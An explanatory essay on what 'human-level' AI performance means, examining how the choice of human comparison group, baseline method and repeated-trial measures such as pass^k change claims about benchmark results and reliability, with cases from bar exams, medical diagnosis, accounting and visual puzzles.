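# Human-level performance as a standard for AI reliability: the median person, the expert and the person who fails

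## What does it mean to hold an AI system to a human standard?

Companies, researchers and regulators call an artificial intelligence (AI) system "human-level" when it does as well as people on some task, and listeners tend to infer that it could take over the work those people do. What the phrase means depends on which people the system is compared with and what counts as doing as well as they do.

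Whether an AI system performs at a human level can depend on the task, as two sets of results for Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, show. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, from undergraduate to research level, that most adults could not begin to solve. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the model solved 87% of the problems in the first three tiers and 88% in the fourth and hardest. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, gave the same model 85 picture puzzles. It solved three (3.5%), while the three people who took the test averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per puzzle. Five of the puzzles show a tangle of closed loops, drawn to look like real rope, and ask how many separate loops there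 are. The model got all five wrong, and each person got all five right. When the researchers let the model write and run its own image-analysis code, it solved 43 of the 85 puzzles, but still none of the tangles.

A similar contrast appears among quiz questions alone, so the difference between those two tests may not fully explain it. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz competition in which systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer more than 90% of questions correctly, well above the human rate. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4o often missed a question that 67% of people answered correctly.

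### The basic terms

A benchmark, such as FrontierMath or the set of picture puzzles, is a fixed collection of test items that researchers use to measure a capability. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that companies and the press base their claims about AI "surpassing humans" on benchmark results, although extended trials in real settings would be better evidence.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI system. The reference population is the larger group they represent, such as all adults or all licensed accountants. For the rope puzzles, the baseline came from three people, who scored between 94.1% and 97.6%. Three people may be enough for a task that nearly any sighted adult can do. On most tasks, people's performance varies far more, so the choice of people can determine the result. In *From Human-Level AI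 Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticize AI researchers for often using whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers, and then reporting the result as a comparison with "humans".

A score at the 90th percentile is higher than 90% of the scores in the reference population, so the same score can have a different percentile in a different population. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, only 7 of the 666 contestants at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad had perfect scores, which means a perfect score beat about 99% of the contestants. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four AI models and reported that each scored the full 42 points. That score would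 rank even higher among all teenagers, because the contestants are already among the best young mathematicians in their countries.

The median person is the one in the middle when a reference population is ranked by performance. The mean, or average, is the total of all scores divided by the number of people, and a few very high or very low scores can pull it away from the median. The pass mark is the lowest level of performance that an examiner, employer or regulator accepts from a person or a system for a stated use.

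*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports how 42 students and eight AI models did on essay questions from the Thai bar exam. The examiners marked the models' essays without knowing that models had written them.

| | Points out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Median student | 11.5 |
| Mean of the students | 12.04 |
| Mean of the eight models | 13.12 |
| Conventional pass mark | 15 |
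| Two best models (tied) | 20 |
| Best student | 21 |

Five of the eight models scored no higher than the median student, but two strong models raised the models' mean to about a point above the students' mean. It would therefore be fair to report that AI beats the average law student. The median student scored well below the pass mark, so a model could outscore most of the students and still fail the exam.

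A human baseline below 100% can reflect differences in people's criteria rather than mistakes. Ng's *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* gives the example of a factory that checks phones for scratches, using one worker's judgements as the answer key. If a second worker disagrees with the first on one phone in ten, the "human-level" score is 90%, even though the two may differ only in how long a scratch must be before they count it. An algorithm that scores 91% agrees with the first worker slightly more often than the second worker does. Ng advises settling on a minimum scratch length and worrying less about beating the 90%.

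Reliability means both how consistently a system succeeds across repeated tries, small changes in the task and unusual conditions, and how bad its failures are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean only that a model consistently gives correct answers. The wider sense matters for practical decisions because a system that makes one disastrous error a year may be worse to depend on than one that makes a trivial error every day.

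### Rank among people, or the demands of the task

Specialists in testing distinguish two ways of setting a standard. A norm-referenced standard depends on rank among other people. In a race with medals for the first three finishers, for example, a slow runner wins a medal if nearly everybody else is slower. A criterion-referenced standard depends on what the task requires, however many people meet it. For example, a swimming pool might let children into the deep end once they can swim 25 metres.

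Much public talk about AI is norm-referenced. The Yale Review quotes the claim of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT is "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". Even if that is true, a patient cannot work out from it how often ChatGPT misses a cancer, because Altman does not say how often doctors miss one. A system's ranking also depends on the people it is compared with, so if medical schools improved, ChatGPT would rank lower even if its diagnoses stayed the same.

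Criterion-referenced standards have their own trouble, which is that they are hard to compare with one another. Romero and colleagues give the example of memory, which a tester can measure by how many two-digit numbers a person can recall. There is no obvious way to set that figure beside a level on a scale of reasoning. Their remedy combines both kinds of standard. They first grade each question by what it demands, using a written rubric, and then estimate *p*, the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly. The difficulty of the question is

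*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

where *B* is a base that the researchers fit to the data. If *B* were 10, a question that one person in ten can answer would have difficulty 1, and a question that one person in a hundred can answer would have difficulty 2. A system's level on such a scale would then carry the same human meaning in reasoning as in memory.

No one has tested the whole world's population, so the researchers start from real results, including those of international school tests, and ask a language model to extrapolate to everybody else. The human side of the comparison therefore rests partly on an AI system's estimate. They checked the method by predicting full-sample results from subgroups and report low errors for the best versions. Even a perfect scale of this kind would not settle what level to require of an AI system. An engineer who knows that one person in a hundred can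 spot a certain crack in a bridge still has to decide how often an inspector can be allowed to miss it.

### Three claims behind one phrase

Someone who calls an AI system "human-level" may be making any of three claims:

- **(a)** The system scores at least as well as the median person.
- **(b)** Every failure it makes is one that some person also makes.
- **(c)** It meets the pass mark we would set a person for this job.

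Claim (a) is norm-referenced and concerns total scores, so it doesn't show which questions the system got wrong. Claim (b) concerns individual mistakes and requires only that someone, somewhere, makes each one, even if it is a different person each time. This is a lowest-performer baseline, a comparison with the weakest members of a population or with anyone who has failed the task. Claim (c) is criterion-referenced and has no content until someone specifies the job.

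The three do not always hold together. On the Thai exam, a model with 12 points would have done better than the median student and still failed, so (a) would hold without (c). On a test that nearly everybody passes, (c) can hold without (a), because a system can barely pass and still rank below most people. Reaching a pass mark of 15 out of 30 does not establish (b) either, because a system could pass while losing 15 points to errors that no student would make.

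Claim (b) is also hard to check because it is about everybody. None of the three people who counted the rope loops got a tangle wrong, but among three thousand people somebody surely would have. A defender of (b) can therefore keep looking for someone who makes the same mistake as the system. Finding one would show that a person can make the mistake, but not whether it is common among people or whether the system makes it far more often.

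### What depends on the difference

People compare AI systems with humans for different reasons. For those who argue about whether AI systems have humanlike intelligence, (b) is the most useful, because a test score is weaker evidence of a machine's abilities than of a person's. A person who can do research mathematics can almost certainly also count loops of rope. As The Yale Review's essay observes, one human skill often predicts others like it, and tests for people assume that nobody taking them has memorised large parts of the internet. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, so the pattern of its mistakes also becomes evidence. But a system whose mistakes are unlike ours may still be intelligent in some other way.

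A decision to deploy a system usually depends on a standard close to (a), though the median of all adults is rarely the right comparison. In *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, McNeilly proposes comparing the system with the "Best Available Human Option", the person who would realistically do the work otherwise, given the time and money available. McNeilly's example is a quarrel among neighbours over how to split the cost of repaving their road. A lawyer would have cost hundreds of dollars, so McNeilly asked an AI system. It hardly mattered whether the system was as good as an excellent lawyer, since nobody was going to hire one. McNeilly drops this rule for air safety, nuclear power, some medical procedures and criminal sentencing, where the tolerance for error is too low. These exceptions are sensible, and they amount to a switch from (a) to (c).

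Legal liability requires (c) from the start. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took the care the situation called for. A surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient gains nothing by proving that other surgeons have done it too, and ranking high in the profession would not help much either.

People arguing in public conflate the three claims, and two replies recur. The first is that people make mistakes too. McNeilly argues this, and objects to the double standard of forgiving a trusted colleague's rare error while treating an AI system's error as proof that nobody can trust it. The second is that no person would make *that* mistake. The Yale Review's essay supports this reply by emphasizing the "unhumanlike failures" of systems that do advanced mathematics and then get a schoolchild's problem wrong.

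Occasionally, someone tests how people do on a question that AI models get wrong. In a puzzle that spread online in early 2026, a person wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and has to choose whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich gave each model the puzzle ten times. Five models chose to drive every time, and 33 never did. The usual response was that people would fail too, so Wunderlich had a polling company put the same question, with the same two options, to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive.

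About 2,850 people chose to walk, which is more than Wunderlich expected and enough to refute the claim that no person would make this mistake. Some of them may have tapped a button without reading carefully, since the polling company gave them little reason to take care. Their mistakes don't do much to defend the models, though, because most people got the question right, while 33 models, a majority of those tested, got it wrong all ten times. On this one question, those models satisfy (b) but not (a). The writer Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have argued in public about roughly this issue, whether a model's mistake should be excused because a careless minority of people make it too.

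## Which people is the AI compared with, and how are they measured?

Checking whether a system does as well as the median person requires first choosing which people to compare it with. That choice can change the result considerably, as it did for GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers in the United States, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure. A later re-analysis compared the same score with different groups of people and found rankings from well above the median to slightly below it.

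### One bar exam score, four rankings

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, where multiple-choice questions and essays each carry half the points. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to trace the top-10% figure to its source. OpenAI's technical report gave no source, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. But the researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam mentioned in a footnote that they had used a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for a similar exam of its own, and its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

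Most people who take the bar exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeaters and 284 were first-time takers. Repeaters score much lower than first-time takers. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and about 282 in July, and GPT-4's score is only at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

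July has its repeaters too, about 23% of candidates nationally, so Martínez next estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-timers alone. No chart exists for them. Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve, which two numbers describe completely: the mean, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. First-timers average 143.8 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half, and the examiners scale the essays to match, which makes the mean total 287.6. The standard deviation can be worked out from a pass rate:

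σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*

Here *x* is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and *z* is the pass mark's distance from the mean in standard deviations, determined by the share of people who score below it on a bell curve. On the resulting curve, about 31% of first-timers score below 270, which corresponds to a *z* of about −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is about 10 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

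The last comparison is with people who passed. The most common pass mark is 270, so out of every hundred first-timers, 31 fail and 69 pass. GPT-4 beats 62 of the hundred, but 31 of those 62 are the people who failed. That leaves 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its results section and tables give 45%, and the arithmetic agrees with them.)

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
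|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90 | about 95 | about 69 |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

On the essays, the part of the bar exam closest to lawyers' actual work, GPT-4 outranked only 15% of those who passed. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost the same result as the original (75.6% correct, against 75.7%), but found that the essay grading had departed from the official procedure. The essay score is therefore in doubt, and even the 15% figure may be too high.

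According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. But the February figure is hard to defend as a rank among test takers in general, because it comes from the sitting with the most people who had already failed. Which of the other three figures to use depends on what the percentile is for. Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, considers first-timers the most accurate comparison, unless the percentile is supposed to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer, in which case the comparison should be with people who passed.

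The choice of comparison group doesn't affect whether GPT-4 passed, because it scored 28 points above the passing score of 270. A candidate who scores exactly 270 also passes, and beats 58% of February's test takers, 37% of July's, 31% of first-timers and none of those who passed.

### Trainees and experienced doctors

Medical research shows a similar split. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of how often generative AI models reach the right diagnosis, and found an average of 52.1%. Seventeen of the studies also reported physicians' accuracy. The reviewers divided those physicians into non-experts, meaning trainees and residents, and experts, meaning everyone further on in their careers. The non-experts were 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the models, and the experts were 15.8 points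 more accurate. A writer could therefore cite the review to show either that AI diagnoses about as well as doctors or that it is clearly worse, depending on which group of physicians they use for comparison.

The first writer's claim would have weaker support. The 95% confidence interval for the gap with non-experts, roughly the range of values consistent with the data, ran from 14.5 points in the models' favour to 15.7 points in the doctors'. "No significant difference" therefore meant that the studies did not establish who was better, not that the two were equal. The interval for the gap with experts ran from 4.4 to 27.1 points, all in the doctors' favour.

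Takita and colleagues also rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or the cases might have been in the model's training data. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* adds that the review did not account for how each study worded its questions to the models. The search for studies ended in June 2024, and most of the studies tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the percentages are out of date. But any model whose accuracy falls between a trainee's and a specialist's will still reach human level by one comparison and fall short by the other.

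### Four proposals for the reference population

Researchers have to propose a comparison group for claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds, because these claims have no ready-made group like the candidates who take an exam.

The broadest proposed comparison group is the world's population, which Romero and colleagues used for their difficulty scale so that it wouldn't depend on whoever is easy to recruit. They warn that this population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so "human-level" performance may be easier for AI to reach than if the comparison were with educated, healthy people. For example, if a fifth of the world's people were too young or too ill to attempt a reading question, a system at the 50th percentile would outperform those 20 people in every hundred and only 30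 of the other 80, or fewer than four in ten of the people who could attempt it.

Romero and colleagues answer that they use the world's population only to set the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water set a temperature scale. Anyone can then place a narrower group on the scale, such as students or accountants, and compare an AI system with them. That seems right for measurement, but people who read "human-level" in a headline won't know that the population includes babies. The scale also depends on extrapolating from the people tested to all of humanity, and the accuracy of that varies. One of the source questions gives a man's pace length and asks for his walking speed, and 19% of the 15-year-olds tested got it right. An estimate for all of humanity has to allow for schooling, forgetting and illness. In the researchers' checks, the typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points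 on one set of reasoning tests and 12 to 16 points on an international school test.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by researchers then at Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school diploma. The researchers want a broad sample because they are interested in the full range of human abilities. They limit it to adults with this education because they also want to predict how a system will cope with real situations, which call for knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through formal education.

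They would give people and the AI system the same tasks, and work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They write that a system above the median on all ten is likely to perform well in many real-world contexts. The median person would fail this test, so it is stricter than "as good as the median person" suggests. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to go together, so the true share must be larger, but still well short of half.

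*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a more educated person still, defining AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Critics tend to drop a task from the criteria once a machine masters it, even if people had thought it required human intelligence, and a fixed human example is meant to make that harder. The definition requires breadth as well as depth, and AI systems are scored from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Its weak point is the word "well-educated", which could cover a new graduate or a professor, either of whom will know a great deal about some subjects and very little about others.

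The fourth proposal, Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework (2023), compares systems with skilled adults, so the comparison group depends on the task. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at least the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system at least the 99th. Among systems built for a single task, the paper lists the voice assistant Siri as competent, the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly as expert, and the chess computer Deep Blue as a virtuoso.

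Chess shows why the word "skilled" is useful. Many adults barely know the rules, so a program could beat the median adult and still lose to most members of a chess club. But somebody has to decide who counts as skilled. For translation, it could be anyone who speaks both languages or only professional translators, and a system might rank as an expert against the first group and not even as competent against the second. Two systems with the same label on different tasks may also have outperformed very different groups of people.

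These proposals answer different questions. Someone who wants to know how general a system's abilities are has good reason to compare it with a broad sample of adults. But an employer who wants to know whether it can keep the company's accounts should compare it with accountants, because the median adult can't do that job.

### The average person, the best person and the best attempt

Anyone who tests a group of accountants has to turn their scores into a baseline. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a study by Mercor, which sells expert-made data and benchmarks for AI. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience, and gave them four tasks based on closing a company's books at the end of a month. Without using AI, they had to search the company's working files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table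 of results.

The accountants' mean score was about 37%, the best was about 90% and the worst was zero. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Opus 5 beat both the mean and the best score, so the choice of baseline makes no difference for it, but it would have for earlier models. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' mean in spring 2025, and its later model GPT-5 reached about 69%, which is far above the mean but far below the best accountant's score.

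The 37% also needs care because it measures performance on tasks originally meant to defeat AI models, not how often accountants get a company's books right. In the files, the task writers hid requirements that built on one another, and overlooking a single number could ruin the score. They predicted an average of 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. Barton acknowledges all this and does not conclude that AI can replace accountants, whose work includes talking to clients and deciding what to ask them. Mercor calls the participants "junior", but some employers might call them mid-level because of their licences and experience. By that standard, they scored well below the task writers' prediction of 55%.

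If the baseline is the best person tested, how demanding it is depends on how many people take the test. The best of 12 accountants is probably not among the best in the country, and the best of 1,200 would probably do better. Burnell and colleagues describe their top profile by the 99th percentile, partly because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They add that even a representative sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability, so a system that reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

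A baseline that takes the best human score on each task can also be higher than every individual's average. Suppose one person scores 90 on the first of two tasks and 50 on the second, and another person scores the reverse. Each averages 70, but the baseline is 90. A system that scored 80 on both tasks would beat both people's averages and still fall short of the baseline.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a baseline of this kind to measure skill at designing experiments in AI research. A person or a model gets a research problem, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while the same separate AI system writes the code for everyone. The measure is the computing time needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each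 of the eight problems, and kept only the best attempt on each problem, so the baseline is in effect a team of the best performers, one per problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against this team of winners, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The method favours the people because it keeps their best attempt on each problem but averages the model's six attempts. The multiplier would presumably have been higher against a typical expert. The harder baseline is fairer for a laboratory that could hire the right specialist for each problem, but not for one that has to give every problem to the same researcher.

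Majority vote is a fourth way to combine people's answers. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how people and models answer questions about pictures, reports a human consensus answer for each example, along with how many participants got it right. A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If nine people each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 27% of the time, so voting filters out scattered mistakes but makes common ones more likely to prevail. In Wunderlich's poll about the car wash, a majority vote would record the human answer as correct and leave everyone who chose to walk out of the baseline.

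All four methods have the same problem with tasks that no one person could finish, because beating an individual at such a task shows little. Barton notes that some new benchmark tasks take many experts tens of hours to build, and that one person could not complete them without similar time and help. A team with that time and help would be a better comparison.

The simplest approach, where there is room, is to publish more than one human score. For a game benchmark with 21 possible objectives, Epoch AI marks both the average and the top human score on its chart, so readers can see when a model has passed one but not the other.

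### How baselines go wrong

Many benchmarks have no human scores from which to take a mean or a maximum. *HumanVQA* reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests in which models answer questions about images. About half (51.5%) had no human baseline, and another 27.7% gave a human score without saying how many people it came from. Only about 21 papers reported both. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution, although both strongly affect how well people see. As *HumanVQA* points out, missing details do not prove that a study was run badly, but without them readers cannot tell whether it was.

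In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from research on measurement and AI evaluation and applied it to 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that a model is "super-human". Romero and colleagues summarise the main defects the review found: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and no statement of how uncertain the human score is.

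SimpleBench, a set of 213 trick questions and puzzles about everyday situations, has all three to some degree. The human baseline on its website is 83.7%, from nine people. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, those nine answered only some of the questions, whereas each model answers every question five times. The website used to carry the claim that people did better than every model tested, the best being Claude Fable with 81.9%, but SimpleBench's makers have since crossed it out.

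The gap of 1.8 percentage points is too small to measure reliably with nine people. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is plausible, the margin of error on their mean would be nearly 8 points in either direction. They also took only part of the test, which adds uncertainty because their questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

In *Simple Bench*, an earlier description of the benchmark, Philip wrote that English-speaking people, including smart high-school students, "can score 90%+", while the leading models got less than 50%. That figure is what some people can score, whereas the lower baseline is the average score of nine people. Measured against the higher figure, Claude Fable would have been 8 points behind instead of 2. The difference hardly mattered when the models scored below 50%, since any sensible estimate put people far ahead. A rough baseline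 becomes a problem only when models get close to it, which is also when people start to quote it.

A larger sample does not help if the people and the system take the test under different conditions. One test that Romero and colleagues use has 13 reasoning questions and a two-minute limit. A person's score depends partly on speed, so comparing it with the score of a system that answers in seconds or has no time limit would mix differences in speed with differences in reasoning. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

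Giving people and AI systems equal tools is harder than it sounds. People take the bar exam without books, but as Martínez observes, GPT-4 had learned from so much text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam. Burnell and colleagues think researchers should test an AI system with its built-in tools. They admit this is awkward, because the system's measured intelligence then depends on its tools, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

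TasteVal did not let its experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This rule makes sense if the aim is to compare a person with a machine, but a researcher working in 2026 is likely to have an AI system open. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but gave up because the models scored 100% by themselves, which left no room for improvement.

Effort is the hardest condition to equalise. Candidates for the bar have a career at stake and have usually studied for months, while the people who answered the car wash question in Wunderlich's poll had almost nothing at stake. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting, but the experts still had to learn an unfamiliar set-up. An automated monitor rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague to carry out, and the rejection rate for the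 experts' descriptions was 69% lower in the last 10 hours of computing time than in the first 10. Rejected descriptions used no computing time, so the researchers do not treat the rejections as clear evidence that the experts underperformed.

People score lower when they are rushed, bored or using unfamiliar software, which makes the AI system look better by comparison. Recruiting graduate students or colleagues probably raises the human baseline. Choosing questions because models get them wrong, as SimpleBench did, also favors the people. Because these biases run in both directions, a reader cannot correct for them by assuming that published baselines are generally too low or too high.

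### What a report on a baseline should state

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. AI companies publish the results of these tests in reports that accompany a new model. A company may report that its model scored above the human average without making clear how much expertise those humans had. This vagueness could be dangerous, because scoring above the average virologist is a very different warning from scoring above the average undergraduate.

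The researchers developed the standard in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks a company that used a human baseline to describe the people and how it recruited them, give statistics on their performance, and explain how it elicited that performance and how their test differed from the AI system's. A company without a human baseline has to explain why one would be unsuitable or infeasible, and offer some other point of comparison. These rules cover only what a company discloses, so a baseline of a few tired, inexperienced people would comply if the company described them.

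Full disclosure would still have prevented much of the confusion over GPT-4, because "the top 10% of people who took the Illinois exam in February, most of whom had failed in July" would not have made the same headlines. Taking the other cases into account as well, a useful report on a human baseline would state:

- the reference population, and which people it leaves out
- how many people took part, how the researchers found them, and how many answered each question
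- the time, tools, preparation and pay that the people had, and the time and tools that the AI system had
- how the researchers combined the scores, with the mean, the spread, the best score and a margin of error
- each person's answer to each question, with names removed

Individual answers are the most useful item because readers can use them to calculate the mean score, the best person's score, the best attempt per task or the majority vote. They are also the only way to check claim (b), that for each mistake the system makes, some person makes it too. Romero and colleagues needed results for individual questions together with details of the people who answered them, and they report that such data are rarely public.

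## Why does a median-level score not show that a system is reliable?

Matching the median person does not show that a system is reliable when that person fails, as the median student did on the Thai bar exam. Even when the median person does well, a benchmark score averages results over many tasks, so two systems with the same score can fail in very different ways.

### Two systems that score 95%

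Suppose an insurance company wants an AI system to answer customers' questions and tests two candidates on 100 typical ones. Both score 95%, the same as the company's median employee. One system, Fixed, gets the same five questions wrong every time and the rest right. The other, Random, has a 5% chance of error on every question, so it also misses five on average, but usually different ones each time.

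The company can't tell them apart from one run of the test. If it runs the test four times, Fixed answers 95 questions correctly on every run. Random's chance of getting a given question right all four times is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81.5%, so it will probably answer only about 81 or 82 of the questions correctly on every run.

Fixed is safer if the company knows which questions Fixed gets wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that when failures fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, people can divide the work with the system. If all five of Fixed's errors concern flood damage, the company can send flood damage questions to an employee and leave the rest to Fixed. With Random, any answer might be wrong, so an employee would have to check all of them.

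If the company doesn't know that Fixed gets flood questions wrong, Random may be the better choice. Fixed would give every customer who asked about floods the same wrong answer, even if they asked again to check. Repetition does help with Random. If the company asked it each question three times, the majority answer would be right about 99.3% of the time.

The choice also depends on what the errors are. On the test, a wrong office address counts as one error, and so does telling an uninsured patient that the policy covers an operation. If Fixed's five errors are all about addresses, it hardly matters whether anyone knows about them.

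Matching the median employee's 95% doesn't show what kind of errors a system makes. The employee's own errors could come from a gap in knowledge, like Fixed's, or from occasional slips, like Random's. An employee who knows nothing about flood cover can also usually say so and ask a colleague, which the score doesn't record.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers use two measures for repeated tries. The first, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, and pass^k is the chance of success in all *k*. If a system has the same chance *p* of succeeding on each try at a task, and the tries are independent, then

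pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

A benchmark's figure is the average of these values over its tasks. Each task's value has to be calculated before averaging, because Fixed and Random have the same average *p*, and starting from that average would give the same result for both.

| | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 95% | 95% |
| pass@4 | 95% | 99.999% |
| pass^4 | 95% | 81.5% |

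Random scores almost perfectly on pass@4 but clearly worse than Fixed on pass^4. Which measure to use depends on whether someone can easily recognise a success. A programmer with good automatic tests can ask for four versions of a program and keep one that passes, so pass@4 is close to the programmer's chance of getting a working program. A customer who asks whether a policy covers a burst pipe can't test the answer, and will probably act on the first one.

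Researchers often run a system more than *k* times to get a steadier estimate of pass^k. If it succeeds on *c* of *n* tries, the usual estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* tries that contain only successes. Suppose a system answers a question correctly five times out of six. There are 15 possible sets of four answers, and five contain only correct answers, so the estimate of pass^4 for that question is one third, even though 83% of the answers were correct.

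### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026, a benchmark that applies pass^k to very easy questions. One item shows some coffee mugs, and the system must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The main measure is family pass^4, which requires a model to answer each of the four prompts in a family correctly on four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers with no mistakes.

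Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right on one try. They also scored 100% on family pass@4, meaning they succeeded at least once in every family. Their family pass^4 scores were lower, averaging 85.8% and ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, was outside the top five with 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

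The results also give some idea of whether a model is more like Fixed or Random. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its errors had fallen at random, its chance of getting through a family without a mistake would have been 0.978<sup>16</sup>, or about 70%. It actually scored 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a small number of families. A model that always missed the same 12 prompts, each in a different family, would also get about 97.8% on one try and would score 91% on family pass^4, which is much closer to Astra's score than the 70% expected from random errors.

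Bunched errors help users if the difficult questions have something recognisable in common, and to some extent they do. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Only 58% of the prompts include an image, so visual errors are more common than the mix of questions would suggest. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with vision than with text and symbols. A warehouse manager could reasonably conclude that a person should count the boxes in photographs, but would still have to deal with the other 27% of errors, which have less in common.

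A serious objection to reading 85.8% as a measure of everyday reliability is that the researchers chose questions that models had failed. They tried candidate seed questions four times on each of five models from the first half of 2026, and kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This removed questions that had become too easy to be informative, but it also favoured questions that models answer unreliably. Even if all five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, there was a 46% chance that at least one answer would be wrong and the question would qualify. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd in a model that was otherwise so capable.

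The exam therefore can't show how often a model gets simple questions wrong in general, and the true rate is probably much lower. The objection matters less for the contrast between one try and 16, because both figures come from the same questions. That contrast shows that a model can answer an easy question correctly and then get it, or a close variant, wrong. A less selective set of questions would presumably show the same thing with a smaller gap.

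The questions were chosen because people find them easy and models had failed them. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models still scored higher than the raters on a single attempt, so by the usual standard for a human baseline, those models are at or above human level.

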